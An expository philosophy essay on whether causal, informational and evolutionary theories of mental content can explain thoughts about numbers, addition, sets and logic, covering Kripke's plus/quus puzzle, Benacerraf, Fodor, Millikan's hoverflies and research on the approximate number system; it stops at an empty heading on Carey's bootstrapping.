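# Whether Naturalistic Theories Can Explain How Thoughts Are About Numbers, Addition, Sets and Logic

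## What it takes for a thought to be about addition

In the philosophy of mind, the *content* of a thought or a symbol is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. The belief that Cleveland lies between New York and Chicago is about three cities. The belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 is about some numbers and an operation on them. Desires and intentions have content too. If someone intends to see a play on Wednesday evening but stays at home, she has not done what she intended. Philosophers describe this in terms of *accord*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a state of affairs accords with a belief if it makes the belief true, and an action accords with an intention if it fulfils the intention. To ask about the content of a thought is to ask what would accord with it and what would not.

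A *naturalistic theory of content* explains content by facts that do not already involve meaning. Candidates include the causes of a thought, the function for which evolution or learning selected a brain state, and what a person would do in various circumstances. This restriction rules out some obvious answers. Suppose a friend says that Maria means addition by "plus" because she intends to use the word for addition. That may be true, but her intention also has content, and a naturalist wants to know what gives it that content.

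A child learns the word "dog" among dogs, which act on her eyes and ears, and a theorist can start from that contact to explain what her thoughts are about. A theorist has no such starting point for numbers if, as most philosophers think, numbers cannot act on the senses.

### Why numbers, functions, sets and logic are a hard case

An *abstract object* is something without location or causal powers. Philosophers have no standard account of where the abstract ends and the concrete begins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001). But they widely agree that numbers and pure sets (sets built up from the empty set alone) are abstract if they exist at all, and that rocks, trees and human beings are concrete. Four apples have a weight and a location, but the number four has neither. The number also doesn't seem to be an idea in somebody's head. The German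 logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that if numbers were ideas, one person's 17 would be a different thing from another's, and the two people would have no common subject to agree or disagree about.

Functions, like numbers, are not physical things. A function here is a rule that takes inputs to an output, and addition is the function that takes any pair of numbers to their sum. Addition tables and calculators are physical, but each covers a finite number of pairs, while addition covers infinitely many. Logical operations are not physical either. The operation that "and" stands for takes two statements and yields a truth only when both are true. Unlike the spoken word "and", the operation has no place or time and no effects on listeners.

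Nominalists, who deny that there are any abstract objects, still have to explain how a person who has mastered "plus" differs from a person who has mastered "times", even if neither word names anything.

The best-known statement of the difficulty concerns knowledge. Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, compared two sentences, "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentences appear to have the same form, and Benacerraf thought that one theory of truth should cover both. Certain numbers would then make the second sentence true, just as certain cities make the first true. But he also required that an account of mathematical truth make it possible to understand how people come to know some of these truths, and he favoured a causal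 account of knowledge. On that account, if Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle must be part of a causal explanation of her belief. No fact about the number 28 could be part of a causal explanation of anyone's belief that 28 is perfect.

The logician Kurt Gödel suggested that people have something like a perception of mathematical objects, since the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that the comparison has little content until someone describes how this faculty connects people to the objects, as physiologists and physicists have begun to do for sight.

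He mentioned in passing that he also believed in a causal theory of reference, on which a word stands for a thing partly because the word's users have had causal contact with it. This gives the difficulty a second form, which bears directly on content. Roland (2010), in *Nominalism and Causal Theories of Reference*, reports it as a common argument against abstract objects, that reference is causal and abstract things are causally isolated, so we cannot refer to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism* has an example that makes the causal premise attractive. Two people who attended the same university each had a friend there called John Smith, a philosophy student who later married a woman named Mary. They assume that they knew the same man, but there were two John Smiths. When one of the speakers says that John Smith has divorced, she is talking about the man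 she knew, because he is the one she had dealings with, whereas nobody has ever had dealings with the number two.

The premise that we can think only about things that have affected us is probably too strong. People can talk about the first baby born in the year 3000, who has had no effect on anyone, because they can describe her. Descriptions work for numbers too, since "the smallest prime above 100" picks out 101. But what a description picks out depends on what its words mean, and the important words here, "prime" and "above", are themselves mathematical. We would still have to explain how those words come to be about numbers.

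A weaker demand remains, modeled on one that the philosopher Hartry Field made about knowledge. Field asked for some explanation, not necessarily a causal one, of the match between people's mathematical beliefs and the mathematical facts, and he thought it unacceptable to treat the match as a brute fact. The corresponding demand about content is to explain, causally or otherwise, why a thought is about one abstract thing and not another. Content is *determinate* when some fact makes one candidate meaning correct and its rivals incorrect.

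### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke supplied the most famous rival in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. He called it quaddition, or *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 50 for 20 and 30. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125, but quus gives 5 because neither number is less than 57.

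Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Even if she has correctly added every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, her answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Faced with "68 + 57" for the first time, she writes "125". Kripke imagined a sceptic who tells her that she has made a mistake, because she has always meant quus by "+". The same argument applies to real people, who have added much larger numbers, because everyone has a largest number they have added and the sceptic can set the threshold above it.

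The sceptic accepts that both functions are well defined and that 68 plus 57 is 125. She questions what the sign "+" stands for. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, distinguishes signs from what they stand for by writing one number as 23 in ordinary numerals, XXIII in Roman numerals and 10111 in binary. The sentence "10111 + 1 = 11000" is true in binary and false in base ten, although the mathematical facts are the same in both cases.

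The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and complete access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, so the doubt is not about evidence. If she still cannot find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there is none. Kripke thought this conclusion intolerable when applied to all meaning, and an ordinary purchase shows why. Suppose a student buys one textbook for $68 and another for $57 and says she owes $5. Her claim is false, but if she had meant quus by "+", "57 + 68 = 5" would have been true.

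Kripke set two conditions on whatever fact makes a thought be about addition. First, the fact must single out addition by determining the correct answer for every pair of numbers, so that the answer to "68 + 57" is 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition and reports that both supporters and critics of naturalistic theories accept it. Second, the fact must show why the thinker is justified in answering "125". Philosophers disagree about what this second condition amounts to, and some deny that meaning carries obligations at all. The extensionality condition is the better first test, because a theory that fails it fails regardless of who is right about justification.

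### Which function, which objects, which structure

Discussions of mathematical content often run together three questions that are worth keeping apart.

The question about plus and quus is which function a thought is about, and therefore whether "125" or "5" is the correct answer to "68 + 57".

Even when every answer in arithmetic stays the same, it can be in doubt which objects the number words name. Benacerraf's *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965) describes two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their parents teach them numbers by telling them which sets the numbers are. Both boys learn that 1 is the set whose only member is the empty set, ∅. Ernie learns that the number after x is the set containing x and all the members of x, while Johnny learns that it is the set containing only x.

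| Number | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Ernie and Johnny agree about every sum and about how many marbles are in a bag, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. On Ernie's account it is, because each number contains all the smaller ones. On Johnny's account 17 has just one member, which is 16. Ordinary people can't settle the question, because nothing anyone does with number words bears on it. Benacerraf concluded that 3 is not a set at all, since it cannot be both Ernie's set and Johnny's, and there is no reason to prefer one. He went further and denied that numbers are objects. Anything can occupy third place in a suitable series, and in his view arithmetic describes the structure that all such series share.

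A relabelling makes a similar point without sets. Let "3" name the number 7 and "7" name the number 3, and leave the other numerals alone. If "+" kept its meaning, "1 + 2 = 3" would now be false, so "+" has to change as well. The new operation exchanges 3 and 7 wherever they occur among the inputs, adds as usual, and exchanges 3 and 7 again in the result. The inputs 1 and 2 give 3, which is exchanged for 7, and "3" now names 7, so "1 + 2 = 3" is still true. So is "3 + 4 = 7". With matching changes to "less than", "prime" and "the number of", every sentence keeps its truth value, including "There are 3 apples in the bowl".

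Someone who speaks of "the numbers" might mean 0, 1, 2 and so on, or a longer series that obeys the same axioms but also contains elements nobody could reach by counting up from 0.

An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. Showing that each numeral names the number it seems to name does not exclude quus, which is a function on those same numbers. Showing that "125" is correct after "68 + 57 =", and likewise for every other pair of ordinary numerals, does not decide between Ernie, Johnny, the relabelled language and the longer series, which all give those answers. The function and structure questions are also separate, as the ordinary rule for addition shows. The rule is that x plus the number after y is the number after x plus y. Quus breaks this rule, because 56 quus 56 is 112 but 56 quus 57 is 5, not 113. The longer series obeys it. Someone who already had a secure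 grasp of the rule would therefore have excluded quus without settling which series she was thinking about.

A theorist may reasonably decline to say which objects the numbers are. If arithmetic is about a structure, as Benacerraf held, there is no further fact about which things fill its places, so a naturalist who finds none has missed nothing. Some platonists (philosophers who believe that abstract mathematical objects exist) need not single out particular objects either. On the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls full-blooded platonism, any series of the right form makes arithmetic true.

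According to *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions*, number words do refer to particular things, but we do not know which. Benacerraf had dismissed unknowable facts of this kind as hardly tenable, so the disagreement is about whether there could be such a fact with nothing to reveal it. Gómez-Torrente (2015) argues from principles about the essences of numbers and sets that numbers are neither Ernie's sets nor Johnny's, but allows that they may be things of some other kind. Both positions are still open, but no bill or proof depends on which is right. By contrast, a theorist who declined to say which function a thought is about would have to allow that the student with the two textbooks might owe $5.

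### A test for theories of content

We can test each naturalistic theory in the same way, by asking which facts it uses, which rival meanings those facts rule out, and which they do not.

On the simplest theory, a person's past answers fix what she means by "+". These answers are natural enough facts, at least if they can be described as marks and sounds. They rule out multiplication, since she has answered "5" and not "6" to "2 + 3". They also rule out any version of quus with a threshold low enough to conflict with an answer she has already given. But they do not rule out the infinitely many functions that match her answers so far and differ from addition in cases she hasn't yet answered. They also do not help settle the object question or the structure question.

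The theorist might reply that the thinker learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of each size, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. That would exclude quus, provided that "count" means count. But the sceptic can interpret "count" as *quount*, where quounting is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which has 57 or more things in it. Her past counting fits both interpretations. If the theorist replies that she meant counting, the theory relies on a fact about meaning and is no longer naturalistic.

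## Causal and evolutionary theories of content applied to numbers

A person's past answers cannot rule out quus, because they cover only the sums she has already done. Causal theories of content instead explain what a thought is about by what causes it, and evolutionary theories explain it by the useful job that thoughts of that kind have done. Both usually assume that people think with *mental symbols*, brain states that stand for things and combine much as words do. Philosophers often write these symbols in capitals, so DOG is the symbol that occurs when someone thinks about dogs.

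The symbols that matter for arithmetic and logic include PLUS, which stands for a function, SEVEN, which stands for a number, and EVERY, which stands for a logical operation. This operation takes two properties, such as being a dog and being a mammal, and yields a truth when everything that has the first also has the second.

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* reduces causal theories to the formula that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Dogs cause DOG to occur, so DOG expresses the property of being a dog. Addition causes nothing, so the formula does not apply to PLUS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that the usual response is to treat the formula as only a sufficient condition. Symbols with the right causes get their meaning from them, and PLUS gets its meaning in some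 other way, perhaps from its role in inferences. This response is consistent, but it leaves the causal theorist without an account of mathematical thought. More developed causal theories rely on probabilities and laws, which might seem to cover things a thinker has no ordinary contact with.

### Information and necessary truths

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains content through the information that a signal carries. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, illustrates Dretske's definition with a thermometer. Suppose the alcohol stands at 3.5 centimetres. This fact carries the information that the temperature is 10°C if the height guarantees the temperature, so that the probability of 10°C, given that height, is 1. In general, a signal r carries the information that p when

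P(p | r) = 1

Now let p be a necessary truth, such as 68 + 57 = 125. The probability of p given r is P(p and r) divided by P(r). Since p is true in every case, "p and r" holds exactly when r does, so the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. This is true for any signal that has some chance of occurring. The thermometer therefore carries the information that 68 + 57 = 125, that 7 is prime and that every dog is a dog, and so does a barking dog.

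Information in this sense therefore cannot explain why one belief is about a certain sum and another is about primes, because each belief carries both pieces of information. It also cannot explain mistaken beliefs about arithmetic. A false equation has probability 0 whatever the signal, so no signal carries the information that 68 plus 57 is 5, although a student can believe that it is.

Some thoughts that involve numbers are contingent. The sight of a bowl can carry the information that it holds seven apples. But it then also carries the information that the number of apples is the fourth prime, because 7 is the fourth prime and so the two claims are true in exactly the same circumstances. A child can think that the bowl holds seven apples without having heard of primes.

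Causal theorists have amended Dretske's definition to deal with other difficulties, including one about specificity that Ryder describes. A perception of a tuba carries the information that a tuba is present and also that a brass instrument is present, yet the perceiver may not know what a brass instrument is. Dretske limited content to the most specific information that a signal carries and is causally sensitive to. This excludes the brass instrument, but it also excludes arithmetic. One claim is more specific than another when it entails the other but is not entailed by it. Every claim entails every necessary truth, at least in the sense that the claim cannot be true while the necessary truth is false, so necessary truths are the least specific information there is. The requirement of causal sensitivity excludes arithmetic too. A thermometer responds to the temperature because the temperature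 could have been different, but 68 plus 57 could not have been anything other than 125.

Other theorists have relaxed the requirement of probability 1. On one version that Ryder mentions, a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. All necessary truths would then be equally most probable, since each has probability 1 whatever state occurs.

A theorist might do better by starting with a calculator. When its display shows 50, this carries the contingent information that someone has keyed in two numbers whose sum is 50. It also carries the information that quus gives 50 for those two numbers, since both must be below 57, where quus and addition agree. A display of 125 does distinguish the two functions, because one of the inputs must then be 57 or more, and quus would give 5. But this depends on what the calculator does with larger inputs. For a person who has never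 added such numbers, the corresponding fact would be about what she is disposed to do.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor proposed a causal theory based on laws and how they depend on one another to solve the disjunction problem. On a dark night, a cow can cause someone to think HORSE. If a concept meant whatever causes people to think it, HORSE would mean *horse or cow*, and nobody could ever mistake a cow for a horse.

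On Fodor's solution, cows cause HORSE only because horses do. If horses lost the power to cause HORSE, cows would lose it too. But if people got better at recognising cows at night, horses would go on causing HORSE. Fodor calls this one-way relation *asymmetric dependence*. A symbol means whatever its other causes depend on in this way. In terms of possible worlds, the theory requires that some world where only horses cause HORSE be nearer to ours than any world where other things cause HORSE and horses do not.

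Because the theory relies on laws, it can allow for thoughts about things that do not exist. There may be a law that unicorns would cause UNICORN, even though no unicorn ever has. Numbers are different, because a unicorn would have effects if there were one, whereas numbers, if platonists are right, exist but have no effects.

Fodor made no exception for mathematics in his account of concepts. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn quotes a passage in which Fodor treats TABLE and PRIME NUMBER alike. Anyone who can think about tables as such has the concept TABLE, and anyone who can think about prime numbers as such has the concept PRIME NUMBER. This describes what it is to have a concept, but it does not explain what makes a thought be about prime numbers, which is the question for a naturalist.

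Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that causal theories are a kind of dispositional theory, because they concern what a thinker would apply a symbol to. Kripke had objected to dispositional theories that nobody has a disposition to add numbers too large for a human brain, and that nobody can tell what a person would do with a bigger brain. Fodor replied that scientists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if there were ideal gases. Boghossian thinks this is a fair reply to the second objection, but notes that it does not show that people have dispositions covering infinitely many cases.

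Suppose physical events can stand in for the missing causes. Children learn "+" partly by pushing heaps of counters together, so perhaps the joining of heaps causes PLUS. For heaps below 57, any event that fits plus also fits quus, and neither the law linking plus to PLUS nor the law linking quus to PLUS could fail without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem with jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. If a person cannot tell them apart, each mineral's power to cause JADE depends on the other's, and the theory gives neither as the meaning. Only larger heaps can distinguish plus from quus, so the theory has to rely on possible worlds in which the person deals with such heaps.

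Boghossian's main criticism in *Naturalizing Content* concerns how to measure the nearness of such worlds. His example uses XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. WATER means H₂O and not XYZ. Fodor explained this by saying that a world where WATER responds only to H₂O is nearer than one where it responds only to XYZ. Reaching either world would require giving people the ability to tell the liquids apart, but reaching the XYZ world would also require changing their intention to use WATER for the same kind of stuff as the local samples.

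Boghossian replied that this reasoning depends on counting a change of intention as large, which a naturalist is not entitled to do, because intentions have content. If the distance between worlds is measured physically, the XYZ world might well be nearer. Perhaps a tiny change to the tissue of the nose would let people smell XYZ wherever it occurred, while making H₂O unmistakable would take enormous changes. He concluded that Fodor's theory is either false or not naturalistic.

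The same difficulty arises for PLUS. A brain that answered every addition problem correctly would need memory for numerals of any length. A brain that answered every quus problem correctly would need much less, because it would only have to add numbers below 57 and recognize numerals for 57 or more, which it could do by checking at most the first three digits. A flawless quus-calculator may therefore be physically much closer to a human brain than a flawless adder is. People now answer "125" to "68 + 57", so making a human brain into a quus-calculator would also require changing that habit, but a purely physical measure doesn't guarantee that this is a bigger change than providing unlimited memory.

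Boghossian has a further argument, which is especially strong for SEVEN. Background beliefs can connect almost any stimulus with almost any thought. Someone in Australia who sees a currawong (a bird that resembles a magpie) may think MAGPIE because she believes that Australia has no currawongs. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory nevertheless needs a situation in which only magpies could cause MAGPIE. To describe it, a theorist would have to exclude every misleading set of beliefs, and there is no finite list of them. The causes of SEVEN are just as varied, since a calendar or a question about the colours of the rainbow could prompt it, and SEVEN lacks an obvious cause for the others to depend on, as MAGPIE has in the magpie itself.

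### Millikan's hoverflies

Evolutionary theories explain content by biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their defenders usually take an organ's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing. A function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. This helps a theory of meaning allow for error. Someone who answers "115" to "68 + 57" may have made a slip in adding, just as the damaged gland fails to perform a function it still has.

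Boghossian rejects a function-based theory on which a symbol means whatever causes it when everything is working properly. He objects that thoughts often cause other thoughts. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows without any malfunction in her brain, even though no cow caused the thought. Most thoughts in arithmetic arise from other thoughts, so this kind of theory would be especially unsuitable for PLUS.

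Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, asks which rules a creature has the biological purpose of following. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after any passing female. He turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will meet her path. His turn equals the angle of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180°. For an image at 60° moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The fly presumably does not calculate any of this, but he has inherited a mechanism that makes him conform to the rule.

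Suppose that no male in history ever spotted a female whose image moved in a certain direction at a speed between 500° and 510° per second. Millikan invents a rival, the *quoverfly rule*, which is the same except that the male stays at rest when the image has one of those speeds. The two rules fit every past success equally well.

She argues that only the ordinary rule is the fly's biological purpose, because only that rule explains why his ancestors caught females. She compares the case to a fur-lined red coat, which keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined. Adding that the coat is red would not improve the explanation. Similarly, a theorist can leave out the exception for 500° to 510° and explain the ancestors' success just as well.

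The argument holds whatever hoverflies are disposed to do. If the design of their nervous system gave them all a blind spot at those speeds, so that they stayed at rest, the quoverfly rule would describe their behaviour perfectly. Millikan maintains that they would still not have the purpose of following it, since resting at those speeds never helped any of them to reproduce. This gives her theory an advantage over theories based on what people would actually say, because people's habitual errors need not become part of what they mean.

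According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, people do not have the biological purpose of following the quus rule in arithmetic, because their ancestors did not survive by following it.

Nobody inherits the use of "+", so the argument also has to cover rules that individuals learn. In Millikan's example, rats inherit a rule to avoid anything that tastes like what they ate before falling ill. If a rat falls ill after eating soap, the inherited rule and the rat's own experience together produce a new rule. The rat acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The new rule need not be useful, since the rat has this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness.

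The theory can deal with a sum that nobody has done. When an image crosses a hoverfly's retina at an angle and speed that no fly has met before, there is still a turn that the fly is supposed to make. Similarly, someone who has learned to add and meets "68 + 57" for the first time is supposed to answer "125", even if nobody has ever benefited from that answer.

### Sums that no ancestor met

The argument is harder to defend if nobody who contributed to the history of "+", whether an ancestor, a teacher or the learner, ever added numbers above some limit, say 1,000. The rival rule is then to add as usual when both numbers are at most 1,000 and to answer 5 otherwise.

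Addition was useful to a herder, for example, because sheep do not merge or vanish when two flocks come together. A herder who owns 20 sheep and buys 30 more therefore does well to expect 50. This explanation does not involve the number 1,000, and the physical regularity behind it also holds for larger flocks, so the exception is as irrelevant as the redness of the coat. Here Millikan's argument works about as well for addition as it does for hoverflies, and it excludes the rival rule that gives the answer 5.

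Millikan's theory does less well against a rule that gives no answers past a certain point. Let *bounded addition* be the function that agrees with addition when both numbers are no greater than 1,000 and otherwise has no value. Someone who meant bounded addition would be right to answer "125" to "68 + 57", but no answer to "2,000 + 3,000" would be right or wrong. Bounded addition explains every past success. A defender of Millikan can say that "when both numbers are no greater than 1,000" is one more clause that the explanation can drop. An opponent can say that the unrestricted rule covers infinitely many sums that had no part in anyone's success.

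The hoverfly case makes this disagreement easy to miss, because the untested speeds lie in a gap. Flies have presumably succeeded at speeds on either side of it, and a rule that covers both sides will also cover the gap. Numbers above every limit reached so far have tested cases only below them. For very large numbers, even the regularity about flocks has no instances, because the observable universe does not contain enough atoms to make heaps of that size. To say how such heaps would behave, a theorist must appeal to what would happen in a larger universe, or to arithmetic itself.

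Millikan also acknowledges assuming that there is an objective difference between simple properties and artificially constructed ones. Without that difference, no clause would count as an added complication, since someone could take quus as basic and describe addition as quus with an exception for large numbers. Millikan regards the difference as part of common sense and does not defend it, because her project is to explain meaning. The assumption is easy to accept for the speed of an image on a retina, because that speed enters into physical laws, but a difference of the same kind between two mathematical functions needs a separate defence.

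Selection also does not determine which objects the numbers are. A herder whose SEVEN stood for the set that Ernie calls 7 would trade exactly as well as one whose SEVEN stood for Johnny's. The longer series, which has extra elements after all the ordinary numbers, would make no difference to either herder, because no count of sheep reaches the extra elements. If arithmetic is about a structure, the choice between Ernie's sets and Johnny's does not matter, but the choice between the ordinary series and the longer one still does.

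### "Every" and reduced content

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a related problem about general beliefs, which he called the problem of *reduced content*. Suppose a forager believes that every mushroom of a certain kind is poisonous, so she avoids them and survives. Her survival depended on the mushrooms she came across or might have eaten, not on those that grew on another continent a thousand years earlier. If a belief's content is whatever has to be true for the belief to be useful, hers seems to have the narrower content that every mushroom of that kind *that affects her* is poisonous.

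This would change the meaning of EVERY throughout her thinking. If EVERY covered only things that affect her, the thought that every star that never affects her is hot would be true simply because there would be no stars for it to be about. The thought that every such star is cold would be true for the same reason. But if there are any such stars, the two thoughts can't both be true.

If EVERY covered only things that affect people, the thought that every even number is prime would be true, because no number affects anyone. A theorist might loosen the restriction and let EVERY cover the numbers that someone has used in a calculation. But then checking the even numbers that people or computers have reached so far would prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians would not accept that as a proof.

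One reply applies Millikan's test to the words "that affects her". The mushrooms in the forager's path are poisonous for the same reason as the others, which is that the species produces a toxin. Her success came from this fact about the species, so the restriction plays no part in explaining it. This is a good reply for mushrooms, but it relies on a law of nature, and no such law supports the belief that every coin in a jar is copper. If the owner takes out and spends only half of the coins, the metal of the other half has contributed nothing to her success.

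The restriction also differs from the redness of a coat, which has nothing to do with warmth. A mushroom can contribute to someone's survival only by affecting her, so a causal explanation of her success will always concern things that affect her. The quoverfly clause made the rule more complicated and less explanatory. With EVERY, selection needed the restricted content, even though the unrestricted content is simpler. A theorist has to decide whether simplicity or what selection needed matters, and the hoverfly example does not help her, because both considerations favor the rule without the quoverfly clause.

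Another reply is that EVERY has the same function in all the thoughts in which it occurs. Someone who believes that every mushroom of this kind is poisonous is prepared to conclude of any particular one that it is poisonous, whether or not it will ever affect her. Selection may have favoured this general way of reasoning because it was simpler and more reliable than one that first checked whether the thing mattered. This reply seems more promising, but it explains much of what EVERY means by the inferences that people make with it, and the theory would then have to explain how such inferences determine a meaning.

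### How much of thought the theories are meant to cover

Some defenders of evolutionary theories could answer that they never set out to explain thoughts about infinity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these theories mainly address the most basic kind of content, which does not derive from other contentful states, and do not usually cover how people understand meanings. Some concepts could get their content from simpler ones, as UNICORN might from HORSE and HORN.

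PLUS might be a derived concept of this kind. If a thinker already had symbols for zero, the next number and EVERY, she could define addition by the ordinary rule that quus breaks, together with the rule that any number plus zero is that number. But both rules have to hold for every number, so a restricted EVERY would again yield bounded addition. The theory would also have to explain how the symbol for the next number gets its content, which is itself mathematical.

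Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, reports that Millikan wants her theory to cover concepts such as HELIUM and ELECTRON, to be naturalistic, and to let a concept refer to a thing without relying on a description that the thinker associates with it. Burnston argues that the theory cannot meet all three aims for theoretical concepts, since facts about function do not settle whether ELECTRON refers to a kind of particle or to whatever fits a certain description. He proposes limiting the theory to fewer concepts and using other theories for the rest. If he is right about electrons, which at least have effects on people and their instruments, it is hard to see how the theory could do better with numbers.

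The process that gives a symbol its function can be recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan allows for the selection of ideas that people pass on to one another, David Papineau appeals to learning, and Dretske's later work appeals to conditioning. School lessons in arithmetic could therefore confer functions, which removes the worry that evolution is too slow to have produced a concept of addition. The worry about bounded addition remains, because a pupil's lessons are finite too.

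Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed narrower theories. Neander concentrates on the contents of perceptual states, while Shea deals with the representations that cognitive scientists find in the brain and sets aside a person's conscious beliefs. Their theories can be correct even if nobody explains PLUS or EVERY in terms of selection. They could still contribute to an account of arithmetic if people and other animals perceive the number of things in front of them, much as they perceive colour or size.

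## Number as something perceived, and how children get beyond small numbers

Even if the number seven has no effects, a flock of seven sheep does, and some of its effects depend on how many sheep there are. Seven sheep look different from three and take longer to go through a gate. If being seven in number is a property of the flock, as being white is a property of each sheep, brains can respond to it. A causal theorist could then explain the concept SEVEN in the same way as the concept WHITE.

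### Seeing how many

In 1981 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that number is as easy to perceive as colour or shape, according to Shaffer's *Some Recent Existential Appeals to Mathematical Experience* (2006). On Kim's view, three green dots on a page cause an experience of there being three dots, just as a green dot causes an experience of green. He cited experiments in which people accurately judged the number of dots shown on a screen for a fifth of a second, provided there were no more than seven.

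Frege noticed that a pile of playing cards has one weight but can be counted as one pack, four suits or 52 cards. The pile has a number only relative to a way of dividing it into units. Sets avoid this difficulty because a set has definite members. The set of cards has 52 and the set of suits has four.

Maddy (1990), in *Perception and Intuition*, argues that people can perceive sets of medium-sized physical objects. In her example, Steve needs two eggs for a recipe, opens a carton and sees three. Maddy claims that he has perceived a set of three eggs. This requires that there is such a set in the carton, that Steve acquires perceptual beliefs about it, and that the set helps cause those beliefs, just as a hand in good light helps cause the belief that there is a hand. She accepts that some sets are therefore not abstract, since the set of eggs is in the carton with the eggs.

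It is unclear what the set adds to the explanation. If the set of three eggs is in the carton, then so, presumably, is the set whose only member is that set. This second set has one member, but the carton reflects light in the same way whichever set Steve is supposed to be seeing. Maddy could reply that Steve believes there are three, so his belief must be about the set with three members. But then the number of eggs explains what his belief is about, and someone who doubts that sets have locations can accept that explanation too.

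Shaffer objects that nobody has described the mechanism by which people would perceive sets. He compares this perception to the taste of phenol, which a minority of people find bitter and the rest find tasteless. Scientists believe the minority because tasters have more of the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds. Shaffer thinks a causal account of mathematical perception must similarly explain what its detectors are. Neuroscientists have found detectors of roughly this kind for number, but not for sets.

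### The approximate number system

In 2002 the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and his colleagues reported an experiment in which monkeys looked at a display of one to five dots and then, after a short delay, had to judge whether a second display contained the same number. The experimenters varied the size and arrangement of the dots so that the monkeys could not rely on features such as total area. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded most strongly to one particular number. A neuron that responded most strongly to four dots responded less to three or five, and less still to one.

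Psychologists attribute responses like these to an *approximate number system*, which humans share with many other animals. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, not the difference between them. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-old infants could distinguish 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults who have no time to count can distinguish closer ratios, of about 7 to 8. It is therefore easier to tell 5 things from 6 than 15 from 16.

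People also seem to have a separate system that tracks individual objects, but only three or four at a time. *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021) describes a study that provides evidence for two systems. Infants could tell a small number from a large one only when the ratio was at least 1 to 4, so they could not tell 2 objects from 6. Yet they easily tell apart two large numbers in the same ratio, which is surprising if a single system handles both small and large numbers.

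A neuron that responds to three, four and five dots raises the disjunction problem again, because a causal theorist has to explain why it represents four and not *three, four or five*. Some critics also argue that an inexact system cannot represent numbers, because numbers are exact. Clarke and Beck (2021), in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, reject this argument and two others. One is based on the influence of features such as total area on people's judgements of number, and the other on the possibility that animals are responding to something merely correlated with number.

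The argument from area is weak, since area could influence a judgement that is still about number. It is harder for a single experiment to rule out that subjects are responding to other features instead of number. If the number of dots goes up and their size stays the same, total area goes up too. But different experiments can hold different features constant, and only number explains the results of all of them. Clarke and Beck see no need for the substitutes that critics have proposed, such as "numerosities" and "quanticals".

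Clarke and Beck's defence on imprecision depends on separating what a system represents from how it represents it. Someone who judges by eye that a tree is about 40 metres away is judging its distance, even if she cannot tell 40 metres from 41. *Sizes, ratios, approximations* (2021), a published reply, argues that the two are less independent than this defence assumes. It also disputes their further claim that the system represents rational numbers (fractions as well as whole numbers), arguing that the evidence supports only ratios and positive whole numbers. *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) argues that a perceptual relation to groups of objects would explain as much as a perceptual relation to numbers.

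Clarke and Beck are probably right that the approximate number system responds to number rather than a stand-in for it. But a theory of content must also identify what makes a state about one number rather than its neighbours. If nothing in the system distinguishes 57 things from 58, nothing in it makes any of its states about exactly 57. Similarly, the ability to judge distance by eye doesn't pick out an exact number of metres.

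*Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey 2008) describes the approximate system as computing sums and ratios. An animal that estimates the total when groups of 68 and 57 join would expect something near 125. The system therefore excludes quus for groups of that size, since quus gives 5. It does not exclude a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and is one more than the sum otherwise. That function gives 126, which no estimate could distinguish from 125.

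### Carey's bootstrapping

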